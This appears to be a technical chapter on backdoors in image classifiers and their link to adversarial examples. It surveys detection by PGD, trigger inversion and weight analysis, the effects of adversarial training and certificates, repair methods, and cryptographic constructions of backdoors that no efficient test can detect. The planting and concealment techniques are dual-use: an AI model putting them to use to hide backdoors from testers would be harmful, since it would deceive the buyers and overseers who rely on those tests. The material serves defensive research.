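They also measured how much an attacker could reduce one change by accepting a little of the other. On traffic signs, the damage to other predictions fell by almost half when the attacker added a perturbation 5% as large as pure evasion required. The absolute reduction was small, because pure poisoning lowered accuracy on other signs by only 0.27 percentage points. The trade in the other direction is more useful to an attacker. On CIFAR-10, accepting a tenth of the damage from pure poisoning, or about 0.01 points of accuracy, reduced the necessary perturbation by 37%.

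These measurements come from attacks on one image at a time, each with its own perturbation and its own altered model. A backdoor has to work on many images with a single model and usually a single trigger, so the reductions may be different for backdoors.

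## Using the attacks to test a model for a backdoor

An attack can reveal the backdoor in the five-pixel classifier, even though accuracy on clean images cannot. The backdoored model has the weights (4, −2, 2, −1, −6), and the clean model has 0 in place of −6. As before, FGSM at ε = 0.1 lowers the clean model's score for a positive image by 0.9. On the backdoored model, it also raises the fifth pixel from 0 to 0.1, which lowers the score by another 0.6, for a total of 1.5. An image that starts with a score of 1.2 ends at 0.3 on the clean model, which still classifies it as positive, and at −0.3 on the backdoored model, which now classifies it as negative.

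The backdoor makes positive images easier to turn negative, but not the reverse. To exploit the backdoor when raising a negative image's score, FGSM would have to make the fifth pixel darker than black. Clipping prevents this, so the score rises by 0.9 on both models. A tester who counts how often each wrong label appears should therefore find the attacker's target class too often.

A minimum-distance attack shows the same difference between the models, measured as the distance to the boundary. For the image with a score of 0.7, the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is 0.14 on the clean model and 0.09 on the backdoored one. Most of the change on the backdoored model is in the fifth pixel, so the tester can also see which pixel to examine.

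### Where untargeted attacks land

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, reported this kind of skew in real networks. They ran an untargeted attack on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, first against a clean network and then against networks with a WaNet backdoor, using each of the ten classes in turn as the backdoor's target. On the clean network, the wrong labels were spread about evenly over the classes. The backdoored networks classified more than 40% of the adversarial examples as the target class. The same pattern appeared with other triggers and on German traffic signs.

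The journal version, *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), also reports the skew under L2 and L∞ budgets, with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and on ten classes from ImageNet. These results are less useful for detection because, in the 2022 experiments, Mu and colleagues chose the settings of the adversarial perturbation separately for each backdoor attack, which a tester who doesn't know the attack cannot do.

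Both papers support the finding with a theorem about linear classifiers. The theorem gives a minimum for the share of the perturbation's length that lies in the direction of the trigger. This minimum rises with the number of poisoned images and the strength of the trigger, but never exceeds 0.38. In the five-pixel example, the share is 0.77. A random direction in the space of CIFAR-10 images would have a share of about 0.02, so 0.38 is large, but too small to justify the papers' conclusion that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger.

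*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, by Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), reports the opposite result. They ran untargeted PGD for 20 steps at 8/255 against ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with four different backdoors. The target class was among the least common wrong labels. With the WaNet backdoor, the model assigned only 1.03% of the images to that class. Abad and colleagues explain that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest class boundary, which for most images is not the boundary of the backdoor's target class.

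The WaNet network of Mu and colleagues had 94% clean accuracy, and its trigger worked 99.5% of the time. Abad and colleagues' WaNet network had about 79% clean accuracy, and its trigger worked about 60% of the time. A poorly learned backdoor may leave a weaker trace, but this cannot fully explain why Abad and colleagues found no skew. Their BadNets trigger worked 97% of the time, and that network showed no skew either.

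Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested another type of network, the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. They took backdoored models from a public collection and ran five steps of PGD at 8/255 on 3,200 clean images for each model. The table gives the share of images that the models then assigned to the target class when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data.

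| Backdoor | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 20% | 8% | – |
| TrojanNN | Patch designed to excite chosen neurons | 18% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Blended | Faint picture over the whole image | 19% | 0.2% | – |
| SSBA | Faint pattern that differs between images | 16% | 0.1% | 70% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 38% | 4% | 5% |
| BppAttack | Fewer colour levels | 21% | 41% | – |
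| *Even spread over all classes* | | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the skew appears mainly on datasets with few classes. Based on their counts, the trigger seems to matter at least as much as the number of classes. BppAttack produced a strong skew on CIFAR-100, and so did SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

The CIFAR-10 column is also weaker evidence than it looks. Five of its six figures lie between 16% and 21%, which could be the usual share for that class, and there is no clean vision transformer for comparison. WaNet is more convincing because its share grew with the amount of poison, from 11% when the attacker poisoned 1% of the data to 35% at 5% and 38% at 10%. Some of the models with 1% poisoning had learned their backdoors poorly, so this trend also fits the idea that a weak backdoor leaves little trace. On CIFAR-100, PGD favoured some other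 classes as much as the target class in the BadNets and WaNet models, so a tester could easily have mistaken one of them for the target.

### Why PGD finds some triggers and not others

The perturbation budget explains much of this variation. A BadNets trigger on a CIFAR-10 image might be a white square of 3 by 3 pixels. With a budget of 8/255, PGD can change each of those pixels by only 3% of the range from black to white, so in a linear model it would get about 3% of the trigger's effect. If a trigger changes every pixel by less than 8/255, PGD could reproduce all of it.

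Karayalçin and colleagues found support for this inside their networks. At each layer, they took the features of an image with the trigger, subtracted those of the same image without it, and averaged the differences over many images. This gave a "backdoor direction" for the layer. Adding it to the features of clean images made the network assign most of them to the target class, so the direction represents the backdoor. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the change PGD made to the features. A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

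The table gives the averages at the sixth of the twelve layers, on CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning.

| Backdoor | Images that PGD sent to the target class | Images that PGD sent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| WaNet | 0.68 | −0.13 |
| BadNets | 0.05 | 0.06 |

PGD reached the target class largely by activating the backdoor when the trigger was one of the two faint ones, but it seems to have used an ordinary weakness when the trigger was the BadNets patch. The BadNets similarity rose to 0.29 near the end of the network, but Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this mostly to the label. In those late layers, any two images that a network assigns to the same class tend to have similar features.

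The same caution applies to Mu and colleagues' comparison of features. In the last convolutional layer of their network backdoored with WaNet, adversarial examples were about three times closer to triggered images than a clean network's adversarial examples were. That layer comes just before the final classification, so much of the similarity may only reflect the label that the adversarial and triggered images share.

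### Starting from a triggered image

PGD can also start from an image that contains the trigger. The five-pixel image with the trigger has a score of −5.3. With steps of 0.01, PGD changes the score by 0.15 per step and needs 36 steps to make it positive again. The same image without the trigger has a score of 0.7, and PGD needs 5 steps to change its label.

Yin and colleagues used both effects in a defence published in 2025. According to Karayalçin and colleagues, PGD needed many more steps to change the label of a triggered image than of a clean one, and the new label was often the image's original class. Karayalçin and colleagues also found this return to the original class in their own experiments, with 15 steps at 8/255, though the effect was somewhat weaker. On CIFAR-100, between about 20% and 50% of triggered images returned to their original class, compared with about 1% if the new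 labels had been random. In the later layers, PGD moved the features against the backdoor direction, even for images that did not return to their original class. PGD therefore seems to use the extra steps to undo the trigger's effect.

This test requires a suspicious input, such as a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it, as well as a model. It can also give a false positive, since a clean image that the network classifies very confidently may need many steps too. The new label is a second clue. If PGD changes "speed limit" back to "stop sign" for several signs with the same sticker, the sticker probably caused the wrong label, but this doesn't show whether somebody planted the behaviour.

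### Targeted PGD without a control

A tester can aim PGD at a suspected target class instead of running an untargeted attack and seeing which class it produces. Abad and colleagues did this for their ResNet-18 networks, and the table gives the success rates at 8/255. "Input-Aware" is a backdoor in which a second network generates a different trigger for each image.

| Dataset | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-Aware |
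|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.18% | 96.99% | 99.07% | 22.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.19% | 72.90% | 83.05% | 7.14% |
| TinyImageNet | 34.49% | 91.50% | 50.56% | 10.70% |

Abad and colleagues take the high rates as evidence of "alternative triggers", patterns that look nothing like the original trigger but activate the same backdoor. The experiment would need a control to support this. They applied the original triggers to clean models, where the triggers worked at about the rate of chance, but they report no targeted PGD attacks on clean models, or on backdoored models with other classes as the target.

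Without those figures, 98% on CIFAR-10 is not a sign of a backdoor. Against Carlini and Wagner's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the iterative method reached random target classes every time, with less than half this budget on average, so one would expect a rate near 100% with or without a backdoor. The WaNet figure supports this, because PGD succeeded on 99% of images while the real trigger worked on only 60%. The 34.49% on TinyImageNet is hard to interpret, because it would be a strong sign of a backdoor if PGD reached the same class on 5% of images in a clean network, but no sign if it reached 35%.

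Abad and colleagues recognize that targeted PGD may take a route that has nothing to do with the backdoor. They therefore designed a feature-guided attack, which uses PGD to maximize

J(x) = −L(x, t) + β·(φ(x)·d)

Here L(x, t) is the loss for the target class, φ(x) is the list of features just before the final classification, and d is a backdoor direction similar to the one Karayalçin and colleagues used. β sets how strongly the attack pushes the features along d. Computing d requires the original trigger, so this is a research tool that can't find an unknown backdoor.

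At a budget of 32/255, the guided attack reached the target class on 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the backdoor. Plain targeted PGD did at least as well at that budget for every combination of dataset and backdoor that Abad and colleagues tried on ResNet-18, and it took 20 steps instead of 200. The guidance did align the features more closely with d. But d comes from the layer before the final classification, where they found that moving along it mainly raises the target class's logit. A direction computed from ordinary images of that class might have much the same effect, and comparing the two would show how much of d is specific to the backdoor.

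They also ran the guided attack on CIFAR-10 networks after two kinds of repair. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate a clean network.

| Repair | Original trigger succeeds | Guided attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 9% to 21% | 74% to 87% |
| NAD | 8% to 10% | 63% to 85% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs disable the known trigger but leave the backdoor in place. This may be right, but the missing control is a problem here too. Neither repair trains the network on PGD examples, so the repaired networks should be about as vulnerable to attack as ordinary ones, and an attack on an ordinary network would also succeed often. The method also rescales d to length 1, so the attack has a direction to follow even if the repair has made the trigger's effect on the features very small.

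Their warning about untargeted attacks does not depend on this control. A network with a working BadNets backdoor showed no skew towards the target class, so the absence of a skew does not show that a model has no backdoor.

### Trigger inversion

PGD computes a separate change for each image, so it often finds ordinary weaknesses. Trigger inversion instead looks for one small pattern that works on every image. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced the best-known method, which needs the trained model and a set of clean images but no knowledge of the trigger.

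The method describes a possible trigger by a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern gives each pixel a colour. Applying them to an image x produces

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where m is 0 the image stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it completely. For each class t, the tester then solves

minimize L(x′, t) + λ·|m|, over many clean images x at once

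where |m| is the sum of all the mask values. The first term pushes every image towards class t, and the second keeps the mask small. The optimizer adjusts λ as it runs, so that the pattern keeps working on more than 99% of the images.

The five-pixel classifier shows the expected difference in mask size. In the clean model, the smallest mask that turns every positive image negative has a total strength of about 1.5, blacking out the first pixel and changing another by half. In the backdoored model, the mask only has to cover the fifth pixel, at a strength of about 0.83.

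With more classes, the tester looks for an unusually small mask. Suppose ten classes need masks of size 16, 62, 70, 75, 80, 84, 88, 90, 95 and 103. The median is 82, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets 14.8. The smallest mask is 66 below the median, so its anomaly index is 66/14.8, or about 4.5. The method flags any class with a small mask and an index above 2. The next smallest mask has an index of 1.3, so its class is not flagged.

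If the mask were fixed, this search would be the standard way to make an adversarial patch. Because the mask can shrink, the search is a minimum-distance attack with an objective of the same form as Carlini-Wagner's. Unlike Carlini-Wagner, it finds a single change for all images, uses cross-entropy loss instead of the logit difference, and minimizes the size of the mask instead of an L2 length. Since the search is itself an adversarial attack, it always returns some pattern, even for a clean model, so evidence of a backdoor comes only from comparing classes.

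Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored networks for digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. On three of the four BadNets models, the recovered pattern was similar in size to the real trigger. On traffic signs, for example, the mask size was 14.7 and the real trigger covered 16 pixels. On a face-recognition network with a TrojanNN backdoor, the mask size was 311, the real trigger covered 3,481 pixels, and the two were in different places. The search finds the smallest pattern that works, which need not be the one the attacker chose.

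It also flagged some innocent classes, including 23 in a backdoored network that recognized 1,283 people. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2% of clean classes, or 29 out of 1,283, would fall below the threshold by chance, although the clean version of this network had none. Wang and colleagues consider the extra flags harmless because those classes are easier to reach than the others. That is reasonable if you plan to repair the model anyway, but not if you want to know whether a supplier tampered with it.

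### What trigger inversion misses

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, works on images of every class, looks the same each time, and leads to only a few target classes. Wang and colleagues tested several backdoors that break these assumptions.

- **Large triggers.** On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the method failed once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14, about a fifth of the image. With 1,283 classes it still caught triggers covering 39% of the image, because innocent classes then needed larger masks as well.
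- **Many target classes.** If more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own trigger, small masks were no longer unusual. The search still recovered each trigger, so a person looking through the patterns could have noticed them.
- **Several triggers for one class.** The search found only one at a time. With nine triggers, the tester had to find and repair the backdoor three times before all of them stopped working.
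- **Triggers for particular classes.** A trigger that affects only stop signs does not work on all images, so the ordinary search will not find it. Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for every pair of original and target class, which means 1,806 searches for 43 classes instead of 43.

Triggers that change with the image are a more serious problem. Niu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse failed against WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors on all three of their datasets. Wang, Mei and colleagues write in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier inversion methods assume a fixed pattern of pixels and miss triggers such as a change in the image's style. A mask and a pattern cannot describe such a trigger, so a better optimizer would not help.

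Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that an attacker who controls the training can hide a backdoor from known detection methods, including trigger inversion. A model that passes this test may therefore still have a backdoor.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A newer test by Karayalçin and colleagues examines only the model's weights, so it needs no images or attacks. They noticed that faint triggers affect a vision transformer in its early and middle layers, and reasoned that the backdoor might leave a trace in the early weights. The network's final layer has one list of numbers for each class, which it compares with the image's features to compute that class's logit. The test measures how strongly the weights of the first few layers align with each class's list, and adds up the values above a threshold to give the class a score. It flags the model if the highest score exceeds the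 second highest by more than three standard deviations of the other scores.

The test takes about a minute per model. WaNet and BppAttack were easy to detect, SSBA was often a borderline case, and patch triggers such as TrojanNN went undetected. Neural Cleanse has almost the opposite strengths, catching fixed patches but missing WaNet, so it makes sense to run both. The result depends on the threshold and on how many layers the tester includes. Karayalçin and colleagues expect that an attacker with full control over the training could evade the test fairly easily.

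### Deciding between ordinary fragility and a backdoor

None of these signs is reliable alone, but a tester can combine them. The most useful preparation is to train several reference models with the same architecture on trusted data. Even one reference model helps, but with several the tester can also measure how much clean models differ from each other.

1. **Compare with the clean models.** Run PGD and a minimum-distance attack on the suspect and the references, with the same images and settings. The distances are often more informative than the success rates.
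2. **Look for one pattern that works on all inputs.** Run trigger inversion for every class, then apply the smallest patterns to images that the search did not use. If somebody has found a suspicious sticker, test that as well. Apply each pattern to the references too.
3. **Compare the target classes.** Aim the minimum-distance attack at every class in turn, and record where untargeted PGD lands. Compare each class with the same class in the references, since some classes are easier to reach than others in any model.
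4. **Inspect the internal features.** Check whether the suspicious pattern produces a large, consistent change in the early or middle layers, and whether it does the same in the references. For a vision transformer, run the weight test as well.

Each of these tests can accuse a clean model or clear a backdoored one.

| Test | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clean references | The suspect is more fragile because its training was different or worse | The references learned the same poisoned data, or the attack never activates the trigger |
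| One pattern for all inputs | A clean model has a natural weakness that a patch can exploit | The trigger is large, varies with the image or affects only some classes |
| Target classes | One class happens to lie close to many others | The backdoor is weak, has many target classes or needs a visible patch |
| Internal features | Late layers look alike for all images with the same label | The tester has no candidate pattern, or the weight test meets a patch trigger |

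The third test is weaker still without an attack. Wang and colleagues tried an earlier suggestion to check whether a model's ordinary mistakes lean towards one class. It consistently failed on their backdoored traffic-sign network.

The second test deserves the most weight if reference models are available. Suppose a recovered pattern makes the suspect model classify 97% of images as "speed limit", but has that effect on only 2% to 8% of images in five reference models. The suspect model has then learned something that the references have not. Before concluding that an attacker is responsible, the tester should run the inversion on each reference too, because a pattern optimized for one model works best on that model. If the references have equally small patterns of their own for "speed limit", the weakness is ordinary. If their smallest patterns are several times larger, a backdoor is the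 better explanation, and a matching result from the third or fourth test strengthens it.

A user who cannot train reference models can only compare classes within the suspect model. That comparison can show that one class is unusually easy to reach, but not why. To learn whether somebody planted the weakness, the user would have to check the training data and code, or find out who had access to the weights.

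## Whether a defence against one attack helps against the other

A backdoor trigger and an adversarial perturbation are both changes to the input. A defence that makes a model ignore adversarial perturbations stops a backdoor only if it also covers the kind of change that the trigger makes. Some defences against evasion make a backdoor easier to plant.

### Adversarial training can strengthen a trigger

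Adversarial training trains a model to keep the same prediction when PGD alters an image. At a budget of 8/255, PGD barely changes a white sticker used as a backdoor trigger, so the trigger stays almost intact in every poisoned training image. The same budget can reverse many of the faint, non-robust features that ordinary models rely on. Adversarial training therefore reduces the model's reliance on those features, but the trigger still reliably predicts the target class.

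Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, measured this effect by training networks of the same design on the same poisoned data, with and without PGD. They put a sticker in the corner of some images from the target class, at a poisoning rate of 5%, and left the labels correct. The sticker was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 21 by 21 on ImageNet.

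| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | PGD | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The pattern held for smaller triggers and lower poisoning rates. On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised the success rate of a one-pixel trigger from 31.1% to 69.8%. With a poisoning rate of 1%, it raised the sticker's success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. Weng and colleagues report in their supplement that training on FGSM examples also raised success rates, but by less.

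They describe this as a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. The NeurIPS meta-review of their paper suggested a narrower reading, in which robust models rely on different features and so more readily pick up "class-consistent" triggers, which appear only on images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues strengthened such triggers by first running PGD on the poisoned images, which made the ordinary features of the class less useful, as the victim's own training does here.

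Another result from Weng and colleagues also fits the narrower reading better. A CIFAR-10 network with added denoising layers but ordinary training had no robustness to PGD, yet the backdoor worked 99.6% of the time. Giving up adversarial robustness therefore does not protect a model against backdoors.

They also found that adversarial training interferes with a method that looks for poisoned training images by grouping their internal features. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, all the images this method removed were poisoned, but with PGD training only 48% were. Repair by Neural Cleanse, however, worked better after PGD training. After the repair, a complex watermark trigger succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 39.3% for ordinary training. These differences may not come from adversarial training alone, because the attack also changed in both comparisons. The poisoned images had wrong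 labels with ordinary training and correct labels with PGD training.

### The type of trigger matters

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with more kinds of triggers and training. Besides the usual L∞ training, they used spatial training, in which the attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The table combines their results with those from the journal version (Gao and colleagues, 2023).

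| Trigger | L∞ training | Spatial training |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, correct labels | Success reaches 100% at 12/255, then falls to about 0% at 16/255 | About 3% at the smallest budget |
| Blended (faint picture over the whole image) | About 5% at 4/255 | Does not stop it |
| Wave pattern over the whole image | About 0% at 12/255 | Does not stop it |
| WaNet (slight warping) | Stops it easily | Stops it easily |

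Gao and colleagues suggest that spatial training works against patches because moving the pixels distorts the trigger. L∞ training works against faint triggers that cover the whole image, even if its budget is smaller than the trigger's changes to the pixels. For example, the Blended trigger changed pixel values by up to a tenth of the full range, about six times the budget that stopped it.

They call the 2020 findings incomplete because a large enough L∞ budget defeats the patch as well. This is a poor remedy, since clean accuracy fell to about 70% at a budget of 16/255. It may also fail when more of the training data is poisoned, since Weng and colleagues measured a 100% attack success rate at the same budget with a reported poisoning rate of 5% instead of 0.5%.

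A defender who doesn't know the trigger can train against both kinds of change. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the attacks' average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 56%, and one Blended trigger still worked 23% of the time. A defender worried only about backdoors might prefer to repair the model after training. The imitation method NAD, for example, reduced the average success rate to 7.8% on CIFAR-10 with 88.2% clean accuracy, although it needs some trustworthy data.

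Adversarial training has a firmer theoretical basis against another kind of data poisoning, the "delusive" attack, in which the attacker slightly alters correctly labelled training images so that the finished model does badly on clean ones. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proves that the worst-case loss on the altered data is at least as high as the ordinary loss on the original data, provided that the defender's perturbation limit is at least as large as the attacker's. This holds because if the attacker moved an image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered version, so adversarial training covers it. But the guarantee concerns accuracy on clean images, which a backdoor leaves high anyway.

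### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated distance alters the label the model gives it. The proof uses the model's own weights, so it holds whether or not they contain a backdoor. If a trigger changes each pixel by less than the certified L∞ distance, it cannot change that input's label.

The five-pixel classifier shows the limit of this protection. Its backdoored version gives the image (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) a score of 5, and its weights have a total magnitude of 15. An L∞ change of size ε can lower the score by at most 15ε, so a verifier can correctly certify the image for every ε below 0.33. The trigger changes the fifth pixel by 1, three times that limit, and the score falls to −1. An L0 certificate for one changed pixel would cover this trigger, so the verifier could not correctly issue one for this image. Covering a trigger such as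 a 50-pixel sticker would require a much stronger L0 certificate.

Physical triggers are harder to cover because a yellow note on a stop sign produces different pixel changes in every photograph, most of them large. Semantic triggers, such as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's example of a car in a rare colour, fall outside the guarantee. The attacker doesn't alter the photograph, so there is no distance to measure. A certificate would show only that similar photographs get the same label, which may be the attacker's.

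Weng and colleagues tested this with interval bound propagation, a training method that tracks the range of values each part of the network can take when the pixels vary within the budget. On MNIST, it gave the network a certified accuracy of 84.1% but raised the sticker's success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 100%. The certificates still held, because they cover only changes within the budget and the sticker's changes were larger.

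### Detectors made for adversarial examples

A defender can try to reject suspicious inputs instead of making the model robust. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adapted four detectors of adversarial examples in *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*

- **Model mutation** adds random noise to the weights of 100 copies of the network and counts how often the label changes.
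- **Activation space** predicts a label from each layer's output and looks for inputs whose label switches unexpectedly between layers.
- **Kernel density** measures how close an input's final features are to those of normal images with the same label.
- **Local intrinsic dimensionality** compares the distances to an input's nearest neighbours, using several layers.

Only model mutation needed a major change. Carlini-Wagner examples usually lie close to the decision boundary, so a little noise in the weights changes their labels. Triggered images tend to lie far beyond it, like the five-pixel image with a score of −5.3. Jin and colleagues therefore increased the noise until most normal images changed label, and flagged the inputs whose labels stayed the same.

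The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious input as more suspicious than a random normal one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5. In each cell, the first figure is for Carlini-Wagner examples and the second is for triggered images.

| Detector | Digits | Traffic signs | Faces, square trigger | Faces, watermark trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
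| Model mutation | 0.976 / 0.927 | 0.939 / 0.818 | 0.925 / 0.965 | 0.849 / 0.808 |
| Activation space | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.945 / 0.957 |
| Kernel density | 0.855 / 1.000 | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.808 / 0.996 | 0.780 / 0.709 |
| Local dimensionality | 0.925 / 0.967 | 0.907 / 0.993 | 0.829 / 0.877 | 0.851 / 0.759 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the detectors catch triggered images more accurately than adversarial examples. This holds in 10 of the 16 comparisons, and one is a tie. The main exceptions involve the model mutation detector and the watermark trigger, which spreads over the whole image. The adversarial examples came from only one attack. PGD pushes images further past the decision boundary than a Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, so PGD examples could produce a different ranking.

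Two other defences against adversarial examples did not work against backdoors. One classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common label. The other compares the model's predictions before and after reducing the number of colours or smoothing the image. Both rely on adversarial perturbations being fragile, but a backdoor trigger such as a bright square survives the noise and the smoothing. None of these tests included an attacker who knew about the detector, and earlier adaptive attacks on detectors give little reason to expect these detectors to withstand one.

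### Repairing a model with adversarial examples

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei et al., 2023) uses adversarial examples to remove a backdoor from a trained model. The defender needs a small set of clean images but doesn't need to know the trigger. The defender keeps the backdoored model as a reference and repairs a copy of it in two alternating steps.

1. Search for small changes that make both networks give an image the same wrong label. These are the shared adversarial examples.
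2. Update the copy so that it classifies these examples correctly, or at least differently from the reference.

The copy starts out identical to the original network, so the trigger fools both in the same way. Wei and colleagues show that the remaining risk from the backdoor depends mainly on the errors the two networks share. Ordinary adversarial training would also penalize errors that only the copy makes, which have less to do with the backdoor.

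The table gives results for a BadNets trigger on a difficult dataset. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, and i-BAU is an earlier method that unlearns universal perturbations.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Trigger succeeds | Triggered images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 99.98% | 0.01% |
| Fine-pruning | 43.8% | 94.2% | 1.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 5.1% | 0.4% | 4.6% |
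| NAD | 41.0% | 95.6% | 2.3% |
| i-BAU | 41.8% | 99.9% | 0.06% |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 40.0% | 0% | 6.3% |

Only shared adversarial unlearning stopped the trigger from producing the attacker's chosen label while keeping most of the clean accuracy. It gets 97 out of 100 on the combined score that Wei and colleagues use, but that score leaves out the last column. The repaired network still misclassified about 94% of triggered images, compared with 60% of clean ones, so the trigger still works for an attacker who would accept any wrong label. Other patterns may also still produce the target label, as Abad and colleagues argue about other repairs.

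Backdoor repairs developed for convolutional networks often do much worse on vision transformers. Karayalçin and colleagues removed the backdoor direction from the weights of 33 transformers, which lowered the attack's average success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. However, they needed the trigger to find that direction.

### Why clean training data does not stop evasion

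A developer can make a backdoor harder to plant by recording where each image came from, checking its label, reviewing the training code and signing the finished weights. These measures do nothing against FGSM, PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack, which exploit errors that a model makes even when nobody has tampered with its training.

Checking the data and code may not be enough, even against backdoors. Training also uses random numbers, and an attacker who controls only those can plant a backdoor in some kinds of network.

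### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

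One of their constructions works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the network. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier whenever the signature is valid. A tester who can only submit inputs has practically no chance of finding a valid signature. Even a tester who reads the weights cannot compute one, although *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that such a tester can easily see the checker. The construction assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) built a version for image classifiers and found that checking the signatures added considerable computation.

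The other construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that this guarantee is strictly stronger, because such a tester can also run every test that needs only queries. The method applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed while training sets the output weights. The score is a weighted sum of terms of the form

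cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g is a list of random weights and b a random offset. The company draws each g so that g·k is close to a whole number plus one half, where k is the secret key. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period. Since cos(2π(a + ½)) = −cos(2πa), every term changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer.

Without k, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the two apart would mean solving continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of lattice problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. A similar backdoor for another type of one-layer network relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data. If somebody found a fast algorithm for one of these problems, the corresponding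 guarantee would disappear.

### What this means for robustness tests

Suppose an ideal training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If a company could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, it could deliver a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test would reveal the difference. No efficient attack, whether PGD or a future one, could then find those examples without the backdoor key, because finding them would reveal the difference. A buyer who doesn't trust the seller therefore cannot rule out a backdoor by attacking the model.

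The same reasoning limits certificates. A verifier that never issues a false certificate cannot certify the backdoored classifier at any distance that includes the trigger. If the verifier is also efficient, it cannot distinguish the two classifiers, so it cannot certify the clean one either. Conversely, if a training method reliably produces networks that an efficient verifier can certify, nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor in those networks with a trigger inside the certified distance.

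The strong version of the result covers few real networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it requires a single layer of random weights from a known distribution, which pre-trained models do not have. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also easily recover the key by subtracting one from the other. And the key may give its owner little advantage. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the lattice-based construction than the key provides.

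Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor for deep networks that avoids this weakness. The honest and backdoored networks are so close statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling them apart. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The trainer chooses this matrix so that adding a secret z to an input x has almost no effect on the layer's output. The whole network then gives nearly the same result for x and x + z. This is the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example, since a large change to the input barely changes the output. PGD and Carlini-Wagner do not search for such pairs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find pairs of distant inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

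### Replies to the undetectability result

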